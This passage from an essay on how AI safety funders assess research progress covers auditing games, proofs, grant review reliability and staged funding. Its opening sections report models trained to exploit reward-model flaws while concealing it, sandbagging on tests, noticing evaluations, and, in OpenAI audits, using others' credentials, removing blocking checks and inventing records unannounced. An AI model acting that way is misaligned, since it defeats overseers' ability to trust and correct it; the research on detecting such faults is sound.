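The aim concerned reward models, programs that score an AI model's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 flaws in these programs, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and trained the AI model on made-up documents describing them. They then trained it to exploit most of the flaws and to avoid admitting what it was doing. It also exploited some flaws it had only encountered in the documents, which suggested it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, not just a list of habits.

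The four teams knew something was wrong with the model and had up to three days to find out what. Three teams found the hidden objective by combining several methods, including conversations with the model, searches of its training data and an interpretability technique that breaks its internal activity into features. The fourth team failed. It could talk to the model but had no access to its training data or its weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds.

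This is better evidence than a benchmark score because auditors have to find an answer they don't already know, and the result arrives within days. The experiment also suggests that outside auditors need access to training data and weights, although one team's failure isn't enough to prove it. However, the experiment measures how good the auditors are, and a funder still has to ask whether they would do as well with an objective that nobody planted.

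Later versions replaced the human auditors with AI agents. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, also from 2025, an agent found the same hidden objective in 13% of its attempts, and combining findings from many attempts raised that to 42%. *AuditBench*, a 2026 paper, provides 56 models that between them have 14 kinds of planted behaviour. Its agent found the behaviours more easily in models trained on made-up documents than in models trained on examples of the behaviour. Some tools that worked well on their own didn't help the agent much.

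Sandbagging, a different kind of fault in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, proved harder to detect. In December 2025 AISI published an auditing game that tested ten detection methods. One group trained five models, some of which hid their abilities, and a second group could not reliably tell which ones. A team that had tested its detector only on the Anthropic model might have thought the problem was nearly solved.

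Natural faults may be even harder to find. Marks and colleagues had to describe their objective in writing to plant it, and auditors could find those descriptions in the training data. An objective that arises by accident may have no such documents. It may also develop across many stages of training, or take a form that nobody has thought to describe. Nobody knows how many natural faults a model contains, so an auditor who finds none can't tell whether the model is safe or the search failed.

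Suppose that one model in five has a hidden objective and that an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 75% of hidden objectives, a clean result lowers the chance that a model has one from 20% to about 6%. If it finds 75% of the objectives that researchers plant but only 30% of those that arise naturally, the chance that a model has a natural one after a clean result is still about 15%. The audit is useful in either case, but a funder who relied on the figure for planted objectives would put the remaining risk at less than half its true level.

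Researchers can narrow the gap by looking for faults that nobody planted and then confirming them by experiment. OpenAI gives AI auditors a large amount of computing power to search for ways its models might misbehave. The auditors have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and invented replacement records without telling the user. These discoveries show that auditing can find some natural faults, but nobody knows how many it missed, so a funder can't calculate a detection rate from them.

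### What a proof settles

Mathematical proofs offer a certainty that experiments can't, and software can check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. AI models can now do original mathematics. Resolution, which received the $160 million grant, gives the example of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a conjecture about distances between points that AI recently disproved. A safety team can therefore expect a great deal of help from AI with its own theorems, and if it writes the proofs in Lean, a funder doesn't need an expert to confirm that they are valid.

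In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution argues for funding theory partly because theoretical research "has access to more sources of ground truth than empirical metric climbing". Metric climbing here means raising a score by trial and error. An AI agent can produce hundreds of ideas that each raise a score slightly, and someone then has to work out which gains are real, whereas a proof either passes the checker or fails. Elsewhere, Resolution describes theory and experiment as two filters that can catch different kinds of false progress.

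That claim is right about mistakes in reasoning, but Lean checks only that a safety theorem's conclusion follows from its assumptions, not whether those assumptions are true. For example, in debate, a proposed safety method, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a human judges between them. A proof that honest argument is the best strategy would help with a real system only if training leads the system to that strategy. Resolution itself says that debate is useless if practical training can't reach its safe outcomes.

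Resolution acknowledges this limit. It aims to prove its guarantees under certain assumptions about training, rather than for neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI models. It then aims to bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can. Its researchers expect their theories to be simplified versions of reality, so experiments could always add to the confidence that a formal proof provides.

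If a funder paid for theorems, it would soon get many of them, because AI can now readily produce correct proofs and a team can always choose assumptions that make a result easy to prove. The formal statement may also differ from the claim in the team's summary, and Lean can't check whether the two match. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and a machine-checked proof provides little evidence that the definitions are good.

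A better milestone would be progress on the theorem's assumptions. A team could rank them by how doubtful they are at the start of the grant, then report a year later which ones it had removed, weakened or tested on a real model. Removing the assumption that training finds the best possible strategy would be progress, even if the new theorem guaranteed less. An expert would have to judge how much progress, but could point to what had changed. The theorem would also apply to stronger models if its assumptions held for them, whereas a benchmark score carries no such guarantee. Nobody can predict whether such a result will take three months or ten years.

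### Adoption, replication and negative results

AI companies may adopt a safety method for reasons mostly unrelated to safety. RLHF, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is the main alignment technique today, and Geoffrey Irving of Resolution helped establish it. It also made chatbots much more pleasant and useful, so companies would have wanted it even if they had no concern for safety. Adoption is stronger evidence when the method has a downside for the company, such as delaying a release.

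Replication, in which another team repeats the work, mainly catches lucky results and errors. A funder can learn more by having the method tested on a newer model. Developers now release stronger models every few months, so an outside evaluator can test a method finished in January again in October, on a model released after the work ended. This is the most direct way to test, within the length of a grant, whether results on current models predict results on later ones. It covers only one or two generations of models, and a method that works on those may still fail after that.

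A negative result is informative if it changes what other people should do. A team that reports only that its own detector missed most of the deceptive models gives others little evidence about their detectors, but a finding that every detector of that type fails when a model has learned to imitate a weaker one could save several teams a year of work. Any team whose project failed can claim to have produced a negative result, so the funder should ask what the team predicted beforehand and whether its experiment was large enough to find an effect.

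The ratings below are rough judgements, and a particular study can do better or worse than its row suggests.

| Evidence | Tracks safety, not capability | Resists gaming | Predicts behaviour in stronger models | Moves within a grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Only with a comparison at equal capability | Poorly, once the team knows the tasks | Weakly, especially if models recognise the test | Yes |
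| Blind audit for a planted fault | Mostly | Well, if the auditors don't know the fault | Unknown | Yes |
| Machine-checked theorem | If its subject is relevant | The proof does, but the choice of assumptions doesn't | Yes, if the assumptions hold | Unpredictably |
| Adoption by a company | Only if the method costs the company something | Fairly well | Weakly | Often too slowly |
| Replication on a newer model | As well as the original measure | Well, if outsiders do it | For a generation or two | Usually |
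| Negative result | Yes, if it explains the failure | Poorly without a prior prediction | If the same cause will still apply | Usually |

### Can anyone recognise progress on the core problem?

Some researchers doubt that better measures would help, because they think people can't recognise the most important progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that the field was not making real progress and had no "recognition function" to identify it if it happened. He wrote that a billion dollars of funding would produce mostly noise, because researchers choose problems on which they can appear to succeed and funders can't tell good work from bad.

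Yudkowsky's deeper reason is that a safety method has to work the first time it is used on a system powerful enough to defeat the people overseeing it. Researchers can test the method as often as they like on weak systems, which can't do much harm, but the powerful system may differ from those in ways that matter. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, compares the state of the field to alchemy.

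Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic, took the opposite view in *Why I'm Optimistic About Our Alignment Approach*, also from 2022. He argued that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it, including in alignment research. For example, comparing two phones takes some effort, but far less than building a better one. He granted that peer review is noisy, but reviewing a paper still takes much less time than doing the research. If he is right, people can give much of the research to AI systems and judge the results themselves.

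The general principle has exceptions. It is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but mathematicians have proved that no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop. The claim that an AI system will never turn against its operators may be similarly hard to check, while the claim that it did so in a particular test is much easier to check. Leike's argument is therefore stronger for research that exposes failures than for research that claims to rule them out.

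Judging research can also be easier than producing it and still not be reliable enough. Suppose AI agents produce 10,000 research proposals, of which ten are good. Excellent reviewers might accept 90% of the good proposals and only 1% of the bad ones, but they would still end up with nine good proposals and about 100 bad ones. Yudkowsky made a related point in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, arguing that if the judge has flaws, a more powerful system for producing proposals will learn to exploit them.

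Much of the disagreement is about whether there will be early warning of dangerous failures. If strong models fail in roughly the ways weaker ones do, only more often or with worse effects, researchers can find the failures, try remedies and see which work. If some failures appear only once a system can hide its intentions, researchers can learn little about them from success in earlier tests. Hsu and Arnesen found that test scores still help to predict behaviour in real use, which supports Leike's view, but a growing share of models consider that they might be in a test, which supports Yudkowsky's. Neither finding comes from the kind of system Yudkowsky fears most.

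Leike's view fits research on failures that people can produce and observe, such as work on monitoring agents, resisting jailbreaks and searching for planted objectives. It also fits some work on scalable oversight, which helps people supervise systems more capable than themselves, because researchers can practise on problems whose answers they already know. Teams in these areas can often find out within a year if they are failing.

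Yudkowsky's view fits work on what would keep a system safe once it is more capable than its overseers, including the theory of off switches, because a useless definition may look as good as a clever one for years. Interpretability findings can be only partly checked. An experimenter can test whether changing a feature changes a model's behaviour, but not whether researchers have found every feature that matters.

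A funder can apply different views to different parts of its budget. When OpenAI joined the funders of the Alignment Project, it said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that "we do not yet know which approaches will prove most durable". A funder with the same doubts could make a monitoring team's next payment depend on a blind test, but fund a theorist for three years without requiring such a test.

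## Who judges the progress

Even with a good blind test, someone has to decide whether the result justifies more money. Funders make this decision in several ways, and a team that passes under one might fail under another.

### Four ways to decide

At Coefficient Giving, one programme officer comes close to deciding alone, since a typical grant needs only one other person's approval. The officer reads the proposal, questions the team and recommends a sum. The same officer can then follow the team for years, and may notice if it quietly drops the hard part of its agenda. But when the next stage of funding is due, the officer has to judge a team that he or she chose, and a team that has lost the officer's confidence has almost no one else to persuade.

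The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, uses panels of outside scientists to judge proposals. *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) explains that about three reviewers read each proposal and score it from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor) on overall impact and five other criteria. The panel discusses the reviewers' disagreements, and the average score for overall impact largely determines which proposals are funded. The Alignment Project also used an independent panel to choose its projects.

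The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) combines the preferences of several recommenders. In 2025, twelve of them advised Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who supplied the money. Each recommender estimates how much good the first dollar to an applicant would do and how quickly that value falls as the applicant gets more. They discuss the applications and revise their estimates, and Tallinn decides how far to rely on each of them. Software then simulates the recommenders spending the money. In the 2021 round, the simulated recommenders took turns giving $1,000 to whichever applicant each valued most at that point.

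Suppose a recommender with $160,000 thinks the first dollar is worth 10 points at team X and 5 at team Y, and that the value of another dollar falls steadily at each team, reaching zero once the team has $200,000. The first $100,000 goes to X, where another dollar is then worth 5 points, the same as the first dollar at Y. The two teams share the remaining $60,000 so that another dollar stays equally valuable at both. X ends up with $120,000 and Y with $40,000, and another dollar would be worth 4 points at either.

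A team can do well in this system even if only one recommender strongly supports it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists the sums that each group of recommenders, or track, gave to each applicant. PIBBSS, a research organisation, got $12,000 from the Main Track and $1,002,000 from the Freedom Track. Two things may explain part of the gap: the Freedom Track specifically aims to keep AI from concentrating power, and recommenders have less reason to add money once another has funded a team.

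By contrast, many recommenders apparently thought well of FAR.AI, but few put it near the top of their lists. SFF's simulated recommender, which averages everyone's estimates, provided $676,000 of FAR.AI's $919,000.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund changes its recommenders every round. For 2026, it warns applicants that past support doesn't guarantee more, and it requires recommenders to skim every eligible application but not to evaluate each one fully. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi, 2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a recommender in 2024 and 2025, wrote that he had exceeded the required hours and still couldn't seriously investigate all the promising applications. The people who judge a returning team therefore have no stake in the earlier decision, but they may not know what the team promised last time.

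Manifund gives budgets to individual regrantors, who choose projects largely at their own discretion. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million by June 2026, an average of about $15,000 per grant. Some have staged their support informally. Joel Becker gave AI Digest, which makes interactive explanations of AI, $20,000 in July 2025, another $20,000 in two parts that October, and $32,000 in December. He could look at its latest work before each payment without convening a panel.

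The rule for combining judges' opinions affects both how often productive teams are rejected and how often unproductive ones are passed. Suppose three judges each pass 60% of productive teams and 30% of unproductive ones, and make their mistakes independently. The table uses the costs from the earlier worked example, in which one team in five is productive. Values are in millions of dollars per initial team, and V is the value of a productive team's work.

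| Rule | Productive teams that pass | Unproductive teams that pass | Value if V = 100 | Value if V = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 60% | 30% | 3.52 | 51.52 |
| Two of three must approve | 64.8% | 21.6% | 5.52 | 57.36 |
| Any one of three can approve | 93.6% | 65.7% | 3.89 | 78.77 |
| All three must approve | 21.6% | 2.7% | 1.15 | 18.43 |

A majority vote does best at $100 million because it corrects some false stops and some false passes. At $500 million, false stops cost so much that letting any one judge pass a team works better. SFF and Manifund work somewhat like this any-judge rule, which also suits small early grants, where a false pass wastes little money. For a $50 million renewal, a majority seems safer. But three judges who trained together and ask the same friends for advice will tend to make the same mistakes, so the funder will gain much less from having three.

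### How far expert reviewers agree

In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and her colleagues published a study that recreated NIH review with 43 reviewers and a common set of 25 applications. They found no agreement about the applications' quality, either in the scores or in the written critiques. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* reports that each reviewer scored consistently, but that reviewers differed in how they turned a given number of weaknesses into a score.

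*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measured agreement among reviewers in four mock panels, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers began at 0.08. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. Discussion had brought reviewers closer to their own colleagues but not to the other panels. A funder that sees only one panel's final scores could easily mistake the agreement within that panel for a reliable judgement.

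All 25 applications were good enough to win funding eventually, so the result may look worse than it would for a typical mix of applications. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee examined 72 biomedical proposals, each with three reviewers, in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*. Reliability means the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between proposals. For a single review, it was about 0.4 across all 72 proposals, but estimates often fell to zero when the analysis included only the best fifth or fewer. So reviewers may be able to reject bad proposals but still struggle to rank good ones.

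Larger studies with a wider range of proposals still found low reliability. Forscher and colleagues had 412 scientists review 48 NIH proposals, half of which had failed on first submission. They estimated that the average score of three reviewers had a reliability of 0.2, and that reaching 0.5 would take twelve reviewers. The largest study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), used 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29, and the average scores the funders used had a reliability of 0.50 to 0.65. Reaching 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, would take 8 to about 15 reviewers per application.

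The Norwegian data also count against some easy remedies. Reviewers' consistent harshness or leniency explained only 3% of the variation in disagreement, so correcting for it would change little. Specialists in an application's subject disagreed roughly 15% more than other reviewers, perhaps because they knew more about what was in dispute.

*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports that reviewers of proposals for European research funding agreed closely, even before discussing them. But those proposals generally scored well, and reviewers who give almost everyone a high mark can agree without helping the funder choose. One of the Norwegian funders had both the smallest disagreements between reviewers and the lowest reliability for a single review, because its scores were close together.

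Low reliability makes a gate partly a matter of which reviewers a team happens to get. Suppose a funder passes the better half of its teams, and a second panel of the same quality reviews them all again. If the scores follow a bell curve and R is the reliability of a panel's average score, the chance that both panels make the same decision about a team is:

**1/2 + arcsin(R)/π**

At a reliability of 0.5, the panels agree 67% of the time. At 0.2, they agree 56% of the time, which is barely better than the coin-toss gate. Adding reviewers helps, but slowly. If a single review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has:

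**R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)**

If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.25, the average score from a panel of three has a reliability of 0.5, and the average from a panel of nine has a reliability of 0.75. Going from three reviewers to nine would raise the chance that two such panels make the same decision from 67% to 77%. That might be worthwhile for a $100 million payment, but a field with a few dozen grantmakers can't find nine qualified reviewers for every small renewal.

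These studies looked at proposals, whereas the judges at a gate can examine a year or two of work. They may agree more because they have more evidence, but they could also agree more because they rely on things that are easy to count. Forscher's reviewers agreed most about the quality of the investigator, and the researchers suspected that this was because anyone can count papers and past grants. Reviewers who agree can also be wrong. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* found only a weak link between reviewers' scores and what funded projects later produced.

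### The case for written rubrics

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied for AI safety laws and ran out of money in 2025. That June he argued that the main AI safety funders judged policy grants by intuition and should use written scoring rubrics. He was criticizing funders who had turned him down, so his account gives one side of a dispute, but he published the rejection emails from two of them in full.

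He complained that he never knew what his funders expected. He didn't know how many bills they thought the group should influence for $2 million, how often it should appear in the press, or how many officials it should meet. If he had known in 2023, he wrote, he might have refused the job as impossible on that budget, or directed the staff toward what the funders wanted.

Green-Lowe had spent five years helping counties award grants for homelessness services. A housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored the criteria that couldn't be counted, and everyone could see the totals. He wants safety funders to use a similar system, but would let grantmakers overrule the scores after writing down their reasons. He thinks this would make grantmakers check their preferences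 against their stated goals and let applicants plan.

The funders' side comes mostly from emails and conversations that Green-Lowe reported. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) praised the group's policy ideas but doubted its political skill and thought its lobbying record too weak to justify a share of the scarce money available to lobbying organisations. It applied its published criteria, which included track record and cost-effectiveness, "holistically". Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, wrote that it had found more promising opportunities than its donors could fund. A manager at another fund told Green-Lowe that its grantmakers deliberately held different principles. Green-Lowe sent a draft to the five largest institutional funders, and some corrected details, but he didn't think the corrections changed his main point.

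Open Philanthropy's email gave him reasons, and a score of two out of five for political skill would have added little. Hearing those doubts a year earlier, with some idea of what would settle them, would have helped him far more.

One grantmaker objected that a group scored on meetings with congressional staff would arrange hundreds of pointless ones. Green-Lowe replied that the funder could also score the quality of the meetings, and that nobody thinks hygiene checklists lead restaurants to wash their dishes for show. But clean dishes are much of what a restaurant inspector wants, whereas a paper or a meeting is far less directly connected to preventing an AI catastrophe. A fixed scoring system will tend to favour whatever is easy to count, and if the funder adds points for quality, someone still has to judge it.

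NIH reviewers disagreed this widely even though they had official criteria and a common scale. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria and rubrics to bring only small improvements. A rubric could still help with the problem Pier found by specifying how serious a weakness must be to worsen a score by one point.

The stronger argument for written criteria is that a team then knows what to aim for. A funder could provide much of this guidance without a points system by stating what it expects to see before the next payment and which doubts would lead it to refuse. Points make more sense for things like security practices and financial controls, where a team that scores well has usually done the work.

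### Judges with something at stake

AI safety is a small field, so the people who best understand a team's work often know its members. They may be former colleagues or may need the team's help next year. A regrantor who has worked with a researcher may know things that would not appear in an application, but that familiarity also makes it harder to end the researcher's funding.

SFF has recommenders declare their conflicts of interest and, at least in the 2021 round, barred them from funding the groups concerned. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both served on the Main Track in 2025. The institute got $46,000 from that track and $1,561,000 from the Freedom Track, a difference that may be partly because the two had to stand aside. Such a rule prevents the most obvious favouritism but also excludes some of the people who know the work best.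 Manifund's regrantors instead disclose some of their connections beside their grants. For example, when Lauren Mangla gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, she noted that her employer had been working with it.

A less direct conflict arises when donors' wealth depends on AI companies. Suppose an evaluator supported by Anthropic shareholders concludes that the company should delay its next model. If the share price falls, the donors have less to give and may give the evaluator a smaller grant, even if they admire its honesty. Donors may also prefer research that fits their employer's view of safety, even if no one tells them to. A group that wants binding limits on AI companies could then have more trouble raising money than one that helps those companies test their models.

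This is a prediction, since most of the Anthropic money hasn't been given out yet. The company's employees hold varied views, and some may deliberately fund its critics. One critic of these arrangements suggested checking over five years whether groups that recommend binding limits grow more slowly than the rest of the field. The comparison would be useful, although such groups might also grow slowly because their work was poor.

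AI companies also pay for outside research. OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million, about a fifth of the fund's total. It said the money would pay for more of the projects that had already passed review and would not influence the existing selection process.

That arrangement is sensible because a donor that arrives after the experts have reviewed the proposals has little opportunity to steer the choice. But OpenAI's statement covers only the current round. Researchers who hope for more of its money may avoid embarrassing it, and no selection rule can prevent that. The Alignment Project could reduce the problem by asking companies to commit money for several rounds, before anyone knows what the research will find.

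Some critics think the problem goes beyond particular conflicts of interest. A safety nonprofit has to satisfy funders, AI companies and influential people in the San Francisco Bay Area, rather than customers as a start-up does. These groups overlap. The companies employ many of the most admired safety researchers, who influence what other researchers and funders consider promising. A founder who wants to grow quickly needs the largest funder's approval, and so has a reason to choose an agenda that these groups already like.

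If the critics are right, adding more judges from the same circle won't help much, because they will make the same mistakes. MATS, which trains safety researchers, tries to counter this by including people with divergent views on its selection committee and choosing some mentors for variety. The criticism is probably strongest for theoretical work, where judges can rely on reputation instead of results.

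### Safeguards

A funder can bring in judges who don't depend on the field for money or jobs. A statistician can say whether a team's experiment was large enough, and a computer security specialist can try to defeat its monitor, even if neither has a view on the team's larger theory. The judges should submit scores before they talk to one another, since discussion can hide how much they disagreed. For a sample of large renewals, the funder could also have two panels work separately and compare their decisions. Hesselberg and colleagues call this the most direct way to measure a panel's reliability, but say it is usually too expensive. Repeating only ten reviews out of a hundred would cost far less.

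Grantmakers should also record their reasons before they know the results. When the first payment goes out, the grant officer can write half a page on what the team should learn, what would justify more money and what would count against it. Two years later, this record makes it harder to pretend that a disappointing result was what everyone wanted, or to dismiss an unwelcome finding as irrelevant. The funder can share these expectations with the team while keeping the details of any blind test secret.

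Funders can check their judges by scoring their forecasts. Suppose two grantmakers estimate the chance that each of 20 teams will have its main result reproduced by outsiders within two years, and 12 teams succeed. Grantmaker A gives ten teams an 80% chance, and nine succeed. She gives the other ten a 30% chance, and three succeed. Her average Brier score is 0.155, where lower is better. Grantmaker B gives every team a 90% chance and scores 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 he would have got by answering 50% every time. The comparison is fair because both judged the same teams, but the scores measure only skill at predicting replication, and a funder would want more than 20 teams before relying heavily on them.

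A second funder gives a wrongly rejected team another chance. SFF encourages this with matching pledges, which pay out only when other donors give too. These pledges made up about $9.7 million of the $34.3 million it recommended in 2025. Matching also rewards teams that are good at raising money, and other donors add a second opinion only if they examine the work themselves. When the Center for AI Policy applied to SFF, one recommender said they were not a Washington insider and had mainly deferred to people who were.

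## Deciding whether to continue or stop

The funders who turned down the Center for AI Policy may have ended a weak project, or they may have cut off a sound one before it had time to work. The opposite mistake is to keep paying for work the funder would never have agreed to start. Economists have studied both mistakes, and the usual remedy for one tends to cause the other.

### Why funders keep paying

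Suppose a funder pays $10 million for a project that should take two years. After two years the team needs another $10 million to finish, and the finished work will be worth $15 million to the funder. If the funder had known this at the start, it would have refused to pay $20 million. But the first $10 million is gone, and another $10 million now buys work worth $15 million, so the funder pays.

This funder ends up $5 million worse off than if it had never begun, even though it ignores its past spending, as economics textbooks recommend. Its loss is therefore not due to the sunk-cost fallacy (continuing because stopping would make past spending feel wasted), which people often blame for such decisions.

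In *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) showed how a lender's reluctance to stop funding attracts bad projects. In their model, borrowers know whether their projects are quick or slow, but the lender doesn't. The owners of slow, unprofitable projects would stay away if they expected the lender to stop after the first payment, but they can predict that the lender will prefer to continue, so they apply. Economists call this a soft budget constraint. János Kornai developed the idea to explain why firms in socialist economies expected the state to cover their losses.

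The threat to stop becomes believable if the first lender has no money left and must persuade a second one to pay. The second lender wants a share of the return, so the first gains less from supervising the project and supervises it less. The unfinished project is then worth less, perhaps too little for anyone to fund. The threat also discourages slow projects that would have been very profitable. In a fuller version of the model, capable entrepreneurs respond by choosing quick projects with moderate profits.

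Philanthropic funding of AI safety looks more like the case with one lender, because Coefficient Giving supplies most of the money. But Dewatripont and Maskin assume that borrowers know from the start which projects are poor. A safety team may not know whether its agenda will work, and the threat of losing funding can't deter a team that doesn't realise its project is poor.

A large funder can make its threat to stop funding more believable by having renewals compete with new applications. Finishing the project above returns $1.50 per dollar, so a funder with a fixed budget should stop if new teams would return $2. This works only when good new teams are waiting for funding, and Coefficient was short of them in December 2025.

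### Why early failure may deserve protection

A believable threat to stop funding also changes what researchers are willing to try. Suppose a standard method succeeds in half of all years. There is a 36% chance that a new method works every year and a 64% chance that it never works. A team can try the new method for one year, keep it if it works, and go back to the standard method if it doesn't. Over two years, that team can expect 1.04 successes, compared with 1.00 from using the standard method throughout.

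Now suppose the funder will stop any team that fails in the first year. The expected number of successes falls to 0.72 with the new method and 0.75 with the standard one. A team that wants as many successes as possible will stick with the standard method, and the funder will never find out whether the new one works.

In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) worked out how a funder should pay someone when it can't see whether they are slacking, using the standard method or trying a new one. To encourage the new method, the funder should reward later success but pay nothing for early success, which the standard method is more likely to produce. If the new method is very likely to fail at first, the funder may need to reward early failure, because it is then a stronger sign than early success that the person tried the new method. A person who fails and then succeeds should earn more than one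 who succeeds and then fails.

The researcher also needs prompt feedback and a promise of support that lasts beyond the first result. *Incentives for Innovation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2008) gives university tenure as an example of such a promise. In Manso's model, a series of short contracts makes encouraging exploration more expensive and sometimes impossible.

Dewatripont and Maskin's lender would benefit from being able to commit to stopping, but Manso's funder may need to commit to continuing. The more useful commitment depends on what the researchers would do without it. Manso found that a threat to stop discourages both slacking and exploration, so it can help when slacking is the greater danger. People who leave well-paid jobs to work on AI safety are probably more tempted to do safe, presentable research than to slack.

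Venture capitalists may also be more patient than their use of staged funding suggests. Manso notes that the partner who decides whether to stop funding a company usually earns a share of any profits, which gives them a reason to keep funding it for too long. Founders earn most of their money when the company is sold or lists its shares, so an early setback costs them less. A safety funder that copied the staged reviews without these incentives would adopt only the harshest part of the system.

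### A laboratory test

*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested these ideas with 379 people at a Harvard Business School laboratory. In the main experiment, each participant ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, recipe, colour and price. A letter from the previous manager described a strategy that worked fairly well in the business district. The best location was by the school, but a participant who moved there also had to change the recipe and price. The researchers randomly assigned people to different pay schemes.

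| Pay scheme | Participants at the best location in the last period |
|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 40% |
| Half of the profits from the last ten periods | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends after ten periods if profits are too low | 45% |
| The same threat, with a payment of about $2.50 if the game ends early | 65% |

The last two figures leave out people whose game ended early, who made up 18% and 27% of those groups. But the threat had already changed behaviour in the first ten periods. Participants chose a location outside the business district 82% of the time with no threat, 47% with the threat, and 59% when the threat came with a payment. The payment's benefit is less certain than the threat's harm. Among all participants, including those whose game ended early, the payment's effect on finding the best location by the tenth period was too small to distinguish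 from chance.

Ederer and Manso set the profit threshold for avoiding termination at a level that people could reach without exploring, and they say the harm from the threat of termination depends crucially on this. A safety funder creates the same problem when it sets a milestone that a team can meet with conventional work, such as publishing three papers.

The lemonade experiment lasted about an hour, and participants saw their exact profit after every period. The most successful scheme combined early freedom with an accurate reward at the end. A safety funder can provide the early freedom but not the accurate reward, so its long grants may work more like the fixed wage. Only 55% of participants on the fixed wage kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82% under the most successful scheme. A funder that protects a team from early failure therefore still needs a serious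 review later.

### Medical researchers with time to fail

In 1980 Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. Its reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, had strong evidence that it worked by 1984, and shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2007. He later wrote that without strong data by the deadline, his NIH funding would have ended abruptly. People rarely tell such stories about scientists who took the same risk and failed, so a funder needs a comparison that includes them.

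*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compares scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with those funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI appoints scientists for about five years, usually renews them at least once, and lets them change direction. The NIH's main grants last three to five years and pay for a specified project. HHMI scientists publish an average of 29 papers in their first five years but submit only five for review. Azoulay and his colleagues found that achievements during the previous term helped predict who passed the second review, but not the first. When HHMI decides not to renew scientists, it continues to fund them for two years.

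The study compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes, who mostly had to rely on the NIH and similar funders. After adjusting for differences in their earlier records, the researchers estimated that HHMI support increased the number of papers by 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by 97%. HHMI scientists also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that did worse on citations than any of their earlier ones.

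The two groups had similar output for the first three years, and a gap opened only after four or five. A funder that compared them at year three would have concluded that the extra freedom achieved nothing.

HHMI scientists also had more money, and per dollar they published no more papers than NIH-funded scientists. HHMI's selectors may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. The comparison can't separate the effects of long appointments, lenient first reviews and detailed feedback.

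HHMI chooses scientists who have already made important discoveries, often just before they come up for tenure. The results therefore support long, flexible grants for experienced safety researchers more than for founders new to the field. The results are also measured in citations, and influential research may be highly cited whether or not it makes AI safer.

### Active management at ARPA-E

ARPA-E, the US agency for high-risk energy research, supervises projects much more closely. Its programme directors can end a project, change its budget or timeline, or expand it. *Know when to fold ‘em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) used the agency's internal records and found that directors made changes often, especially to timelines. They responded more to poor performance than to strong performance, so they used these powers mainly to limit losses.

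Projects that directors had shortened or cut were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than other projects of about the same final size. The directors may have correctly identified the weaker projects, or the cuts may have disrupted sound ones. The comparison can't show what a project would have achieved if its director had not shortened or cut it.

The agency took more risks when choosing projects. In separate work, Goldstein and Kearney found that directors tended to fund proposals that experts disagreed about, without a significant loss in short-term performance. Directors may have accepted these risks more readily because they could intervene later. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) adds that directors could change the milestones, so a team that learned its first plan was wrong didn't have to keep pursuing an obsolete target.

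In 2001 Tony Tether took over DARPA, the defence agency on which ARPA-E is modelled. He made more use of milestones that ended a project if the team missed them. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) reports that the share of DARPA's money going to university researchers fell by half in this period. The milestones may not have caused the fall, because Tether was also moving the agency toward military applications. Even so, a safety funder should watch for a similar shift away from theorists.

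ARPA-E's methods suit safety research where a programme director can tell that something has gone wrong, such as work on monitoring agents or resisting jailbreaks. Nobody can measure whether a new definition has brought theorists closer to a safe off switch in the way an engineer can measure how much energy a battery stores. Even in energy, good technical management doesn't guarantee that anyone will use the result. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* (2020) describes the agency's limited success in moving technologies toward the market.

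### What happened after the first small grant

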